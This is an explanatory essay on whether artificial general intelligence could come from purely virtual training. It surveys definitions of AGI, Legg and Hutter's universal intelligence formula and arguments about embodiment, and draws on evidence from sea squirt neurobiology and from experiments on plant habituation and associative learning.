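# Can Artificial General Intelligence Come from Purely Virtual Training? Evidence from Animals, People and Machines

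## What "virtual", "embodied" and "general intelligence" mean in this question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a very wide range of tasks. Virtual training is learning only from text, recorded data, simulated worlds or software, without a physical body. AI researchers, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether virtual training could produce AGI. Computers have learned to play chess and write essays without a body, but every creature that people agree is intelligent has a body and grew up using it.

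In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a suitably organised system for manipulating symbols has everything general intelligence requires. Researchers of embodied cognition answered that thinking grows out of perceiving and acting, and that symbols inside a computer mean nothing to the computer. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, trace the present argument over language models back to this disagreement. But much of the argument is about definitions, so two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether AGI needs a body.

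Embodiment means having a body whose senses and movements connect the learner to its surroundings. In the sensorimotor loop, a movement changes what the learner senses, and what it senses guides the next movement. In virtual embodiment, a simulated body senses and acts in a simulated world. Grounding is the link between a symbol, such as a word, and what the symbol stands for. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes Stevan Harnad's 1990 example of the grounding problem, in which a reader who knows no Chinese can follow the entries in a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary forever without learning what any word stands for. A prior is structure that a learner has before its own experience begins, from evolution, design or earlier training.

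### Cognitive work, or all work

Many definitions of AGI count only cognitive work, which is roughly the work a person could do through a computer. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides this into ten abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, adapted from a standard psychological theory of human mental abilities. Each ability is worth a tenth of the score, and 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. The closest thing to a bodily skill on their list is moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately.

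*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also uses ten faculties. It proposes comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, based on what the system accomplishes, not how. It separates mind from body less sharply, since it includes motor movements among the outputs a system could generate, alongside speech, text and computer control.

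Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes him and objects that such a definition is hardly general if it excludes tasks like locomotion. *Levels of AGI*, an influential 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and others, takes a middle position. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it accepts that physical abilities make a system more general but does not require them.

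Other definitions cover everything people do. In the best-known test of this kind, from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must go into an average American home, find the ingredients and make a cup of coffee. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) dates the test to a 2010 item in *Fast Company*. Computerworld reported that Wozniak wanted to design such a robot himself, one that could find the kitchen in an unfamiliar house on its own. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, which requires a machine to be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, many of which are physical. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open how much manual work "most" includes.

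In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) regard the choice of whether to count physical tasks as a judgement about which tasks are valuable. They find it puzzling that Morris and colleagues excluded physical tasks without giving a reason, since checking whether a machine made coffee is no harder than checking whether it wrote a good essay. The choice does seem to be a value judgement, so no experiment will settle which definition to adopt.

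Definitions of AGI determine what hardware the finished system must have, but not how it must be trained. The coffee test requires a body only because the task involves physical actions such as carrying a kettle. The machine might have learned those actions in a thousand real kitchens, or entirely in simulation before it was given arms. Similarly, a system could meet a cognitive definition by taking exams through a keyboard, yet still have needed years of bodily experience to pass them.

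### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter survey what psychologists have meant by intelligence and condense it into a definition that mentions neither people nor bodies: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then express this definition mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns sending each other symbols. The environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent sends back an action. One example is a game with two coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show, and a correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the settled coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the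 rounds. A cleverer player keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

The score of an agent is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next perception, given everything that has happened so far.
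- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of description halves it.
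- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are needed because E is infinite, and infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

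Suppose E contained only two environments. The simple one has a shortest description of 2 bits, so its weight is 1/4, and the complicated one takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. A specialist collects a reward of 0.1 in the simple environment and a perfect 1.0 in the complicated one, so it scores 0.1/4 + 1.0/32, or about 0.056. A generalist collects 0.8 and 0.4, so it scores 0.8/4 + 0.4/32, or about 0.213. By this measure the generalist is almost four times as intelligent, even though the specialist does much better in the complicated environment. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played superb chess and could do nothing else.

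None of the environments need be physical. An environment could represent a kitchen, but the sum includes it as a rule about symbols, and the agent senses and acts only through the channel that carries them. Legg and Hutter add that there is no evidence that a computer could not simulate the physical universe in this sense. They also wonder whether people would score especially well, because so much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human sense organs.

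This does not prove that minds can do without bodies. The formula assumes that only signals and rewards matter to intelligence, so anyone who rejects that assumption will reject the formula. It also measures how well an agent performs, but not how the agent acquired that ability. Nobody can calculate Υ, because nobody can calculate K exactly, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting of environments matters for embodiment because, if environments that obey ordinary physics counted for more, an agent with experience of ordinary physics would score higher relative to one without it.

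### Kinds of virtual training, and four claims about bodies

"Virtual" training can take several forms. A system that learns from text and recordings made by people has no influence on what it is shown next. A system in a simulated world acts and sees the results, often through a simulated body, but the world contains only what its programmers put there. A system that learns in live software, such as a web browser or a programming environment, has nothing resembling a body, but its actions have real results, such as a program crashing or a customer paying.

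Ma and Narayanan describe an imagined agent of this last kind, a language model with file storage and the ability to write its own tools. Its task is to earn a certain sum of money online within a fixed time. It might sell code fixes or data processing, compare the returns and expand whatever pays. A cooperative human follows its instructions, transfers money for it and gets it past websites that block bots. Ma and Narayanan conclude that the task requires no embodiment. The human helper weakens the example somewhat, because the agent relies on a person's body and legal status where it has none of its own.

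People who say that intelligence "needs a body" may have any of several claims in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Being intelligent requires a body | A system with no body that matches people across a very wide range of tasks |
| Becoming intelligent requires a body | A general intelligence that had no body at any stage of its learning |
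| A simulated body is enough | Something essential that physical bodies teach and no simulated body could |
| A body alone is enough | Anything that has a body and lacks general intelligence |

Whether being intelligent requires a body is a separate question from whether becoming intelligent does. An adult who loses all movement in an accident can go on thinking, so a working body is not needed to stay intelligent from day to day. But that adult spent decades moving around first, so the case doesn't show whether a body is needed to become intelligent. A body alone is not enough, since worms have bodies, and hardly anyone argues otherwise. (Ma and Narayanan do write in passing that embodiment is sufficient for intelligence, but they presumably mean for a system that can already learn.) The disagreement is over whether becoming intelligent requires a body, and whether a simulated one would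 do.

### The identical-signals argument

A simple argument suggests that a simulated body would be enough, and it fits Legg and Hutter's set-up exactly. A learner's only contact with the world is through the signals it receives from its sensors and sends to its muscles or motors. Suppose a simulator returns the same signals as the physical world for the same actions, with the same probabilities. At the first moment the learner senses the same thing in either place, so it acts in the same way. That action brings back the same signals, which prompt the same next action, and so on for as long as the learner exists. Its history in the simulator therefore matches its history in the world, and so does everything it learns from that history.

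The match has to hold for every action the learner might take, including actions it never takes. A film of a kitchen shows the right pictures only until the learner tries to turn its head. So the argument supports training with simulated bodies, but not training on text or video.

One objection is that a body is more than a channel for signals, because hunger, hormones, growth and injury change a brain directly. Bakshi similarly treats physical limits, metabolic energy use and the coupling of sensing to movement as part of intelligence. A defender can answer that the simulator should reproduce the hormones and injuries too, which saves the argument but makes the simulator much harder to build and run. Another objection is about meaning. Some philosophers hold that "water" means water only for those who have dealt with the real substance. They could grant that the simulated learner behaves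 identically but deny that its words mean the same. This is a serious point about grounding, but it doesn't affect whether the learner counts as AGI in terms of competence, because the two learners would pass the same tests.

The more serious objection is that no such simulator exists. Real simulators leave things out and cost a lot to run, and a robot trained in one often does worse on real hardware, a loss known as the reality gap. Ma and Narayanan reply that this limit is practical, not theoretical. They point out that digital samples can reproduce a continuous signal without loss if the sampling rate is twice the signal's highest frequency. Human senses are also limited. Beyond a certain resolution, people cannot tell an image from continuous sight, and beyond a certain sampling rate, they cannot tell which of two recordings is better.

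The reply is only partly convincing. It shows that a computer can represent everything a person senses. But a simulator has the more difficult task of computing what the learner would have sensed if it had pushed the cup a little harder, and sampling theory doesn't help with that. Ma and Narayanan themselves expect artificial intelligence to arise first from embodiment, because consistent simulated worlds are so difficult to build. They also concede that bodily experience may be the only tractable way to acquire physical intuition. These concessions matter more than the principle for predicting what will happen in practice.

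The simulator in the argument would certainly be good enough, but a much worse one might be too. Nobody has shown that a learner needs every detail of the physical world to become generally intelligent. Experiments are needed to find out how much detail it needs, and for which skills.

### Who holds what

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, are usually cited for the view that intelligence needs a physical body. Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligence emerges when sensors and actuators are coupled to an environment, and that trying to build it from symbolic reasoning was the wrong method. Dreyfus held that the real world contains more than any set of symbols can convey. *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) continues this tradition. It presents embodiment as the way to unblock progress towards AGI and criticises approaches centred on the brain or on computation for overlooking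 how intelligence interacts with its body and surroundings. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) list embodiment among the ingredients of the highest human achievements, alongside language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. They attribute the limits of chatbots to the lack of a body and an apparent lack of awareness.

A middle position is that interaction is necessary but can be simulated. Ma and Narayanan place two works in this category. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued in 2020 that understanding language requires experience through several senses, which a virtual body could supply. Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 that agents could learn world models, which predict what happens next, by interacting with simulated physics.

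Ma and Narayanan go further and argue that intelligence does not require a body at all. They take five established definitions of intelligence and extract four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, and cite language models as evidence. The other three do need grounding, because an agent must be able to tell better states from worse ones, and must act and observe the results, but software can provide both. Their conclusion follows if the four properties cover all of intelligence, and a critic should challenge that assumption. To the objection that physical intuition may require a body, Ma and Narayanan answer that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That answer concedes the argument if general intelligence is judged by the coffee test, which does require physical intuition.

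In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on an August 2025 workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They hypothesise that embodiment is necessary, though not necessarily sufficient, for generally intelligent agents. Their reasons are that the only agreed examples of intelligence have bodies, and that human abilities are continuous with those of animals such as octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees. They call humans and animals "proofs by existence", but these examples prove only that intelligence can arise in bodies, not that it needs one. They also suggest describing intelligence as behaviour that lets an organism survive and reproduce, which comes close to assuming a body from the start.

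Ma and Narayanan disagree with Fellous and colleagues less than it seems, because the two groups define "embodied" differently. Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. Fellous and colleagues count a physical, biological or simulated system as embodied if it senses its surroundings, acts on them and persists through time. A learner with a simulated body in a simulated world would therefore be disembodied by the first definition and embodied by the second. Both groups could accept that learner as a candidate for AGI, but they disagree about a system that works in live software and has no body of any kind.

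Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi whose July 2026 paper lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, is more cautious. He says the strong claim, that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends the moderate claim that grounding in a body provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. In his view, even a robot that runs on a pretrained vision-language model learns in the wrong order, since it picks up its concepts from internet text and images and only then learns to move, whereas a child moves first. He includes embodiment on his list, which he says is limited to constraints that any general intelligence would require, yet by his own assessment the evidence for that requirement is missing. The paper does not resolve this tension. His evidence supports only the moderate claim, which rules out learning from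 text alone but not a simulated body.

### What animals can show, and the trouble with human data

Much of the evidence about bodies comes from animals, often from experiments that take away some normal experience. If a young animal grows up without a certain kind of movement and later fails at a skill, and the experiment is sound, then that species needs the movement, or something the movement brings with it, to develop the skill in the ordinary way. This doesn't show that every possible learner needs it, since a different brain, or a machine with different priors, might develop the same skill by another route. Bakshi describes the general difficulty as a sample of one, because human intelligence is the only general intelligence available for study, and it is easy to mistake what people happen to have for what any intelligence must have.

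Successes are more informative than failures in one respect, because a single animal that acquires a skill without a particular experience disproves the claim that all learners need that experience for the skill. But a newly hatched bird inherits priors from a long line of ancestors that moved, ate and fled. If it manages with almost no experience of its own, the bodily learning may have happened over the evolution of its species.

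Machines that learn from human data raise a similar problem. Nearly all the world's text and video comes from people with bodies. They wrote that a pan was too hot to hold because they had held one, and they pointed their cameras at what mattered to creatures of their size and needs. If a language model that has never had a body learns from this data to reason correctly about hot pans, that would refute the claim that every learner needs a body of its own. It would not refute the weaker claim that either the learner or the people who produced its data must have had one. Bakshi draws a related distinction, writing that current systems have access to the products of human cultural transmission but not to the process.

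How much the weaker claim matters depends on one's goal. A company that hopes to build AGI from data need not care where the data came from, since the human record already exists and the next model can use it without going through a childhood of its own. Somebody who wants to know whether minds depend on bodies would want a learner trained only in simulation, with no human text or video. Even that learner would inherit something from people. Ma and Narayanan cite a program that mastered Go without studying human games, but people had invented Go and written down its rules.

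## Sea squirts: the animal said to eat its brain when it stops moving

Sea squirts, or ascidians, are marine animals that begin life as swimming tadpoles and spend adulthood fixed to a rock or other surface, filtering food from the water. They belong to the tunicates, the closest living relatives of the vertebrates. When a larva settles, most of its neurons disappear, but the adult grows a new and larger brain. According to a popular story, which is only half right, a sea squirt eats its own brain once it settles because an animal that stays in one place has no use for one. Neuroscientists have used the story to argue that brains exist to control movement, and the argument seems to imply that an intelligent machine would need a body it can move.

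### The story and the argument

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that the young sea squirt searches for a rock or piece of coral to live on, takes root, and eats the brain it no longer needs. He added, "It's rather like getting tenure," and in a footnote credited the comparison to Rodolfo Llinás, a neuroscientist at New York University. Llinás told the interview programme The Science Studio (2002) that he first heard about the biology in 1968 from a scientist named Romer at a meeting on the cerebellum. Llinás called it "a beautiful proof" of his own theory.

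Llinás (2002) sets out that theory in *I of the Vortex*. Plants do well without nervous systems because they stay where they are. An animal that moves has to predict what it is moving into, as anyone can confirm by walking down a hallway with their eyes closed. The sea squirt larva has a simple brain while it swims and digests most of it after settling. Llinás concludes that nervous systems evolve only in "actively moving creatures".

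Daniel Wolpert, who studies how the brain controls the body, brought the story to a much larger audience in his TED talk *The real reason for brains* (Wolpert, 2011). He said that brains exist to produce adaptable and complex movements, and that "there is no other reason to have a brain". He argued that animals can affect the world almost only through their muscles, which even speech, writing and gestures depend on. In his view, a memory or a perception therefore brings no evolutionary advantage unless it changes how the animal later moves. He called the sea squirt the "clinching evidence" for this view.

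Llinás also suggests that thinking is internalised movement, in which the brain prepares actions that the body may never carry out. If so, a machine with no body might lack what thinking developed from. Llinás does not go that far, and said in the same interview that he could imagine a brain in a vat dreaming or thinking.

### The larva and its 177 neurons

Most of the detailed biology comes from studies of the genus *Ciona*. Its larva is about a millimetre long, has roughly 2,600 cells and does not feed. After hatching, it swims towards the surface, guided by a gravity-sensing cell called the otolith. Later it swims away from light, which takes it down to places where it can settle. *Parallel visual circuitry in a basal chordate* (Kourakis, Borba and colleagues, 2019) describes 23 light-sensitive cells that sit around a cup of pigment and detect the direction of light. Another seven, with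 no pigment cup, respond when the light dims and set off a burst of twisting, escape-like swimming. The larva also reacts to touch and possibly to chemicals.

Ryan, Lu and Meinertzhagen (2016), in *The CNS connectome of a tadpole larva of Ciona intestinalis (L.)*, mapped the wiring behind this behaviour. They cut one larva into almost 7,000 slices, photographed them with an electron microscope and traced the connections from slice to slice. They found 177 neurons in the central nervous system and 6,618 synapses, including 1,772 connections to muscle. At the time, the only other animal with a complete map of this kind was the worm *C. elegans*.

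The map shows how light can steer the tail. Light-sensitive cells signal relay neurons at the back of the brain, which connect to a second group of neurons behind the brain. The second group drives ten motor neurons, which make the tail muscles contract. The movement view describes this animal well, because its few neurons mostly turn sensation into swimming.

Published figures for the larval nervous system range from fewer than 100 cells to more than 300, mainly because researchers counted different things. Llinás's figure of about 300 includes cells of every kind. In 1991, Nicol and Meinertzhagen counted about 330 cells in the whole central nervous system, but many of those only line the canal that runs through it. Ryan and colleagues counted a cell as a neuron only if it had an axon, the fibre that carries signals away from the cell, and sites where it passed signals on. Of the 301 cells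 they photographed, 177 qualified and two were doubtful.

Some sources still give lower figures. *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis* (Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues, 2026) gives fewer than 100 neurons and 250 glial cells, which are supporting cells. The magazine Physiology News gives fewer than 100 identified neurons and no glia. These figures probably date from before the full map, and the two sources evidently differ on whether the lining cells count as glia. Larvae also vary slightly. Kourakis and colleagues report that a second larva had four neurons of a type the first had only three of. The count of 177, though exact for one larva, is therefore approximate for the species.

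### Settling down and growing a second brain

Metamorphosis is fast. Capitanio and colleagues raised larvae at 18°C. About two hours after hatching, the larvae were swimming vigorously. By 10 to 11 hours, they had glued themselves down, their tails had stopped moving, and at least half of each tail had disappeared into the body. By 14 to 18 hours, they had grown a stalk and their bodies were turning towards the adult position.

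"Eating" is a figure of speech for what happens: cells die and the body reabsorbs their material. The larva could not swallow anything, because its gut is not yet open. The body also breaks down and reabsorbs the tail muscles and the notochord, the stiff rod that supports the tail.

The adult has a brain of its own, called the cerebral ganglion. *The nervous system of the adult ascidian Ciona intestinalis Type A* (Osugi, Sasakura and Satake, 2017) traced its nerves in animals with neurons engineered to produce a fluorescent protein. Eight main nerves run forwards and ten run backwards, supplying the body wall and the two siphons, the tubes through which water enters and leaves. Others reach the rectum, ovary and the ducts that release eggs and sperm. Biologists think this system regulates feeding, excretion and reproduction.

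In a 2005 review in the *Canadian Journal of Zoology*, Mackie and Burighel wrote that adult sea squirts have "perfectly good brains, an order of magnitude larger than those of their larvae". They added that the adult's behaviour suits a fixed life as well as the larva's suits a mobile one. The NeuroDojo blog post *Sea squirt myths busted* (2008) quotes the passage to rebut the tenure joke. The quoted sentence doesn't specify whether "larger" refers to volume or to the number of cells. Either way, the adult's body has grown far more than tenfold, from a millimetre to several centimetres in length, so its brain is probably much smaller in proportion to its body. That is fair evidence for the movement view, but the popular claim that the adult has no brain is false.

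Biologists long assumed that the larval neurons die and that a reserve of unspecialised cells builds the adult's nervous system from scratch after settlement. *Specification and survival of post-metamorphic branchiomeric neurons in a non-vertebrate chordate* (Gigante, Piekarz and colleagues, 2024) found that the larval and adult stages overlap. In the "neck", a small group of cells between the larva's brain and the motor centre behind it, some cells had already begun turning into neurons and growing fibres several hours before the tail was absorbed.

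To find out whether these cells survived, Gigante and colleagues made them produce a protein that glows green until ultraviolet light turns it red. They exposed larvae to the light and examined them again after metamorphosis. Cells in the new brain contained red protein, which must have come from the larval stage. Unexposed animals had only green protein. The surviving cells probably become the neurons that control the cilia, the tiny beating hairs on the gills that draw in water and food. When the researchers disabled either of two genes active in the neck, fewer nerve fibres reached the gills. However, the researchers could not see the red cells' shapes clearly enough to confirm that these were the gill neurons.

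Other larval cells also contribute to the adult nervous system. According to Capitanio and colleagues, a few motor neurons and a few neurons that use the chemical messenger glutamate survive metamorphosis, and some of the lining cells turn into adult neurons. The larva therefore already carries some of the cells for its adult nervous system while it is still using the larval one.

### The brain as a foraging device

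In *The Fox, the Shrew, and You* (2026), Rogier Mars proposes an explanation that covers both stages of the sea squirt's life. He argues that brains evolved to obtain nutrients scattered across space and time, and calls the brain "a foraging device". The adult sea squirt fits this description because its brain adjusts the flow of water through its body. When the water contains too little food, the animal takes in more of it. Although the adult stays in place, its brain still controls muscles to get food.

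This explains the adult better than the popular story does, but it fits the larva less well. Mars says that the brain serves to bring in nutrients at both stages, yet the larva does not feed. Ryan and colleagues describe its task as surviving and finding a good place to settle, with food and chances to reproduce. Choosing that place counts as foraging only if foraging includes finding food for a later stage of life. The nerves to the adult's reproductive organs also suggest that its brain does more than control feeding. Mars says that his theory needs more evidence than the sea squirt can provide.

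On his reading, the movement argument can hold only if "movement" means any use of muscles. If it means travelling from place to place, the adult sea squirt is a counterexample, since it stays put and has a brain. Under the broader meaning, the adult is consistent with the argument but can't be decisive evidence for it, because it never stopped moving in that sense. Llinás acknowledged that the adult keeps the nerves it needs for filtering, but he treated them as a minor remnant, which is hard to reconcile with the wiring that Osugi and colleagues traced.

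Evidence from other animals for the link between brains and travel is mixed. Some tunicates, the appendicularians, swim throughout their lives and keep their larval nervous system as adults. This suggests that sea squirts lose their swimming circuits because they stop swimming. But sponge larvae swim by beating their cilia, and sponges have no neurons, so Llinás is wrong to claim that every animal that moves has a nervous system.

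### Does an intelligent machine need to move?

Even if brains evolved to control movement, that would not show what a learning system needs. Organs often take on new uses as species evolve. Human brains can do algebra, for example, although our ancestors did not depend on it to survive. The original function of brains explains why animals have them, but machines did not come about through that evolution.

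Wolpert is right that natural selection cannot reward a thought that never affects anything, but this shows only that an intelligent animal needs some way to act, which for animals is muscle. A program can affect the world without muscles, by sending messages or running other software. To show how difficult movement is, Wolpert observed that IBM's Deep Blue could beat almost anyone at choosing where to move a chess piece, while in 2011 a five-year-old could easily outdo the best robots at picking one up. His comparison also shows that a machine can be excellent at one kind of thinking without being able to move a chess piece.

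The sea squirt larva also has only 177 neurons, while the human brain has tens of billions. Its known behaviours are responses to gravity, light, shadow, touch and perhaps chemicals. An animal with so few neurons doesn't have what general intelligence requires, with or without a body. It therefore loses no general intelligence when it settles and exchanges one set of specialised circuits for another.

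The best reply for the movement view is that no known brain, from the sea squirt larva's to the human brain, evolved without a body to control. Energy use may be part of the reason. Mars notes that the human brain uses nine times as much energy as the average organ, and natural selection would probably not maintain such an organ unless it improved what the body did. But brains had to evolve with bodies, because they evolved only in animals, which have to survive and reproduce. Hearts and livers have never evolved without bodies either. AI developers can pay for computing power even if it doesn't help any animal survive.

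A more specific reply, based on Llinás's account of prediction, is that a learner may have to move and see how the world changes as a result before it can think ahead. If so, the body would matter to becoming intelligent. Researchers can't test this idea with sea squirts, because most of what a larva's brain can do comes from evolution and very little from its own experience. Its cells form in a nearly fixed pattern, and it swims soon after hatching. A test would need an animal that learns much more over its lifetime, and a way to control how much it moves.

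## Plants: bodies and senses without a brain

Plants have bodies and senses but no neurons, so they are a test of whether a body in contact with the world is enough for intelligence. They detect light, gravity, touch and chemicals, and usually respond by changing how they grow. Llinás thought they could do without a nervous system because they stay in one place.

Plants have a slow sensorimotor loop. When a shoot bends towards a window, more light falls on its leaves, which affects how the shoot grows next. A few species also move quickly. *Stretch-activated ion channels identified in the touch-sensitive structures of carnivorous Droseraceae plants* gives the examples of the sensitive plant (*Mimosa pudica*), which folds its leaves when touched, and the Venus flytrap, which catches insects. Fast movements are easier to measure than slow growth, and biologists have experimented on both plants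 since the nineteenth century.

### How a Venus flytrap counts

A flytrap's leaf ends in two lobes, each with a few trigger hairs on its inner surface. Bending a hair by 2.9 degrees can set off an action potential, an electrical pulse like those in animal nerves, according to *The Venus flytrap trigger hair–specific potassium channel KDM1 can reestablish the K+ gradient required for hapto-electric signaling*. At rest, the voltage inside the trap's excitable cells is 120 to 140 millivolts below the voltage outside. *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap* reports that the cells fire when this difference shrinks below about 100 millivolts. The pulse and a wave of calcium then cross the trap.

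The plant's response depends on the number of pulses, according to *How (not) to Talk to a Plant*. One pulse has no effect, but two within about 30 seconds of each other close the trap, and its lobes snap shut in about a tenth of a second. A third pulse starts the production of jasmonic acid, a hormone that prepares the plant for digestion, and more than five pulses strengthen that preparation.

The plant therefore needs some record of the first pulse. *Physical intelligence as a new paradigm* describes calcium as a short chemical memory. Each pulse raises the calcium level inside the cells, and the level then falls again. As an invented example, suppose each pulse adds 10 units, the level halves every 30 seconds, and the trap closes at 15 units, so one pulse is not enough. If a second pulse comes 30 seconds after the first, 5 units remain, so the total reaches 15 and the trap closes. If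 it comes after a minute, only 2.5 units remain, so the total reaches 12.5 and the trap stays open. Waiting for a second touch saves energy, because a single touch may be a false alarm.

Strictly, the trap counts pulses, not touches. Burri, Saikia and colleagues (2020) built a model in which one touch could sometimes produce two pulses, and used a small robot to measure how far and how fast a hair has to bend (*A single touch can provide sufficient mechanical stimulation to trigger Venus flytrap closure*). Heat above 40°C can also close the trap without any touch (*Shapeshifting in the Venus flytrap (Dionaea muscipula)*).

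The flytrap inherits its rule and does not need to learn it. A cheap electronic circuit with a slowly leaking charge could follow the same rule. To establish that plants learn, researchers have to show that an individual plant's behaviour changes because of what happened to it earlier.

### Dropping Mimosa plants

The simplest kind of learning is habituation, in which a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus fades. It would be useful to *Mimosa* because, although folding its leaves may deter herbivores, folded leaves photosynthesise up to 40% more slowly.

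In *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower in environments where it matters*, Gagliano, Renton and colleagues (2014) tested for habituation by repeatedly dropping potted plants 15 centimetres onto foam. They kept 28 plants in dim light and 28 in brighter light. Each plant went through seven rounds of 60 drops in one day. The leaves folded at first, but some began to reopen after four to six drops, and in later rounds the leaves stopped closing altogether. The plants in dim light, which had less energy to spare, habituated faster.

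A tired plant would also stop folding its leaves. So before the last round, the researchers shook each plant at 250 revolutions per minute for five seconds, and the leaves folded. Ten minutes later they dropped the plants again, and the leaves stayed open.

Robert Biegler, a psychologist who studies memory, objected that the shake was much more violent than the drop, so it might have triggered a response even in tired plants (Discover, *A String of Unusual Experiments Claim to Show Plants Can Think*). Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski replied in *Plants learn and remember* (2017) that the leaves closed completely after the shake, which they could not have done if the plants had run out of energy. That rules out complete exhaustion, but not partial fatigue that makes the leaves harder to trigger. A better test would use a new stimulus no stronger than the drop.

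Other experiments support habituation over fatigue. *Learning in Plants* describes an older one in which *Mimosa* stopped responding to drops of water but still folded its leaves at the touch of a finger. In *Memory and habituation to harmful and non-harmful stimuli in a field population* (2021), wild plants in Monteverde, Costa Rica, habituated to very light touches but not to simulated damage by a plant-eating animal. If repeated folding had tired the plants, they should have stopped responding to the damage too.

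The evidence that *Mimosa* remembers for a month is weaker. Six days after training, the plants in dim light still kept their leaves as open as before, while the response of those in bright light had declined by 23%. But the researchers measured the leaves only after a full round of 60 drops, by which time the plants could have habituated again, as they acknowledged. After 28 days, they retested plants they had moved to the opposite lighting. Plants moved from dim to bright light did about as well in the first round of retesting as in their first round of training, so they showed little sign of memory. Plants moved from bright to dim light did better than before, but dim light alone had improved results in the original training.

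Gagliano and colleagues argue that fresh habituation can be excluded because the plants' responses were also stronger and less varied over the whole day of retesting. However, their control plants received only a single drop, so they had no untrained group of the same age to compare over a full round. The wild plants in Costa Rica did habituate faster when they had experienced the same touches 15 days earlier, which suggests that some longer memory is possible.

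Vishton and Bartosh (2025), in *Can Mimosa pudica Plants Enumerate Light Exposure Events?*, repeatedly gave *Mimosa* two days with 12 hours of light each, followed by a day of darkness. After about five of these three-day cycles, the plants moved more in the hours before dawn on days when light was due than on the dark day. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover Plants Can "Count"* reports that the researchers then varied the length of the day at random between 10 and 32 hours, and the effect held for days of 12 to 24 hours. Vishton's explanation is that the plants track the number of events and not just the time. Other laboratories still need to confirm the result.

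### Teaching peas to follow a fan

Habituation only weakens a response that the plant already has. In associative learning, an organism links two stimuli, as Ivan Pavlov's dogs did when they began to salivate at a metronome that came before food. In *Learning by Association in Plants*, Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) tested pea seedlings in a similar way, using blue light instead of food and the breeze from a small fan instead of the metronome.

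Each seedling grew in the dark inside a Y-shaped pipe. Three times a day for three days, a fan blew down one arm of the Y for 90 minutes. A light came on 60 minutes after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. For one group, the fan and light were always on the same arm, and for the other group they were always on opposite arms. The light moved between the left and right arms from session to session, so the fan was the only cue to where it would appear.

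On the fourth day, the seedlings reached the fork. The researchers gave 26 of them the fan alone, placed so that it predicted light on the arm opposite the one last lit. The other 19, the controls, had neither fan nor light, and all of them grew towards the arm last lit. In the same-arm group, 8 of 13 seedlings (62%) grew where the fan predicted light, as did 9 of 13 (69%) in the opposite-arm group. Both groups differed from their controls (p = 0.0027 and p = 0.0017). In a second experiment, the effect appeared only in seedlings trained during what had been their daytime.

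The evidence that these peas learned anything looks strong only because every control seedling grew towards the last light. If peas in the dark pick an arm at random, the evidence is weak. In total, 17 of 26 seedlings followed the fan, and a fair coin would give at least 17 heads in 26 tosses about 8% of the time. Adding the daytime seedlings from the second experiment gives 28 of 44, and a coin would do at least as well about 5% of the time.

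Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants* (2020). Markel analysed 103 seedlings that had the fan on the test day and 100 controls. An observer with no other part in the experiment scored them while Markel was in a separate room. The fan had no significant effect in either training group. The controls behaved differently from those in the original study, with only a slight tendency to grow towards the last light. Markel excluded about 40% of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly, and used a different variety of pea because the original was unavailable.

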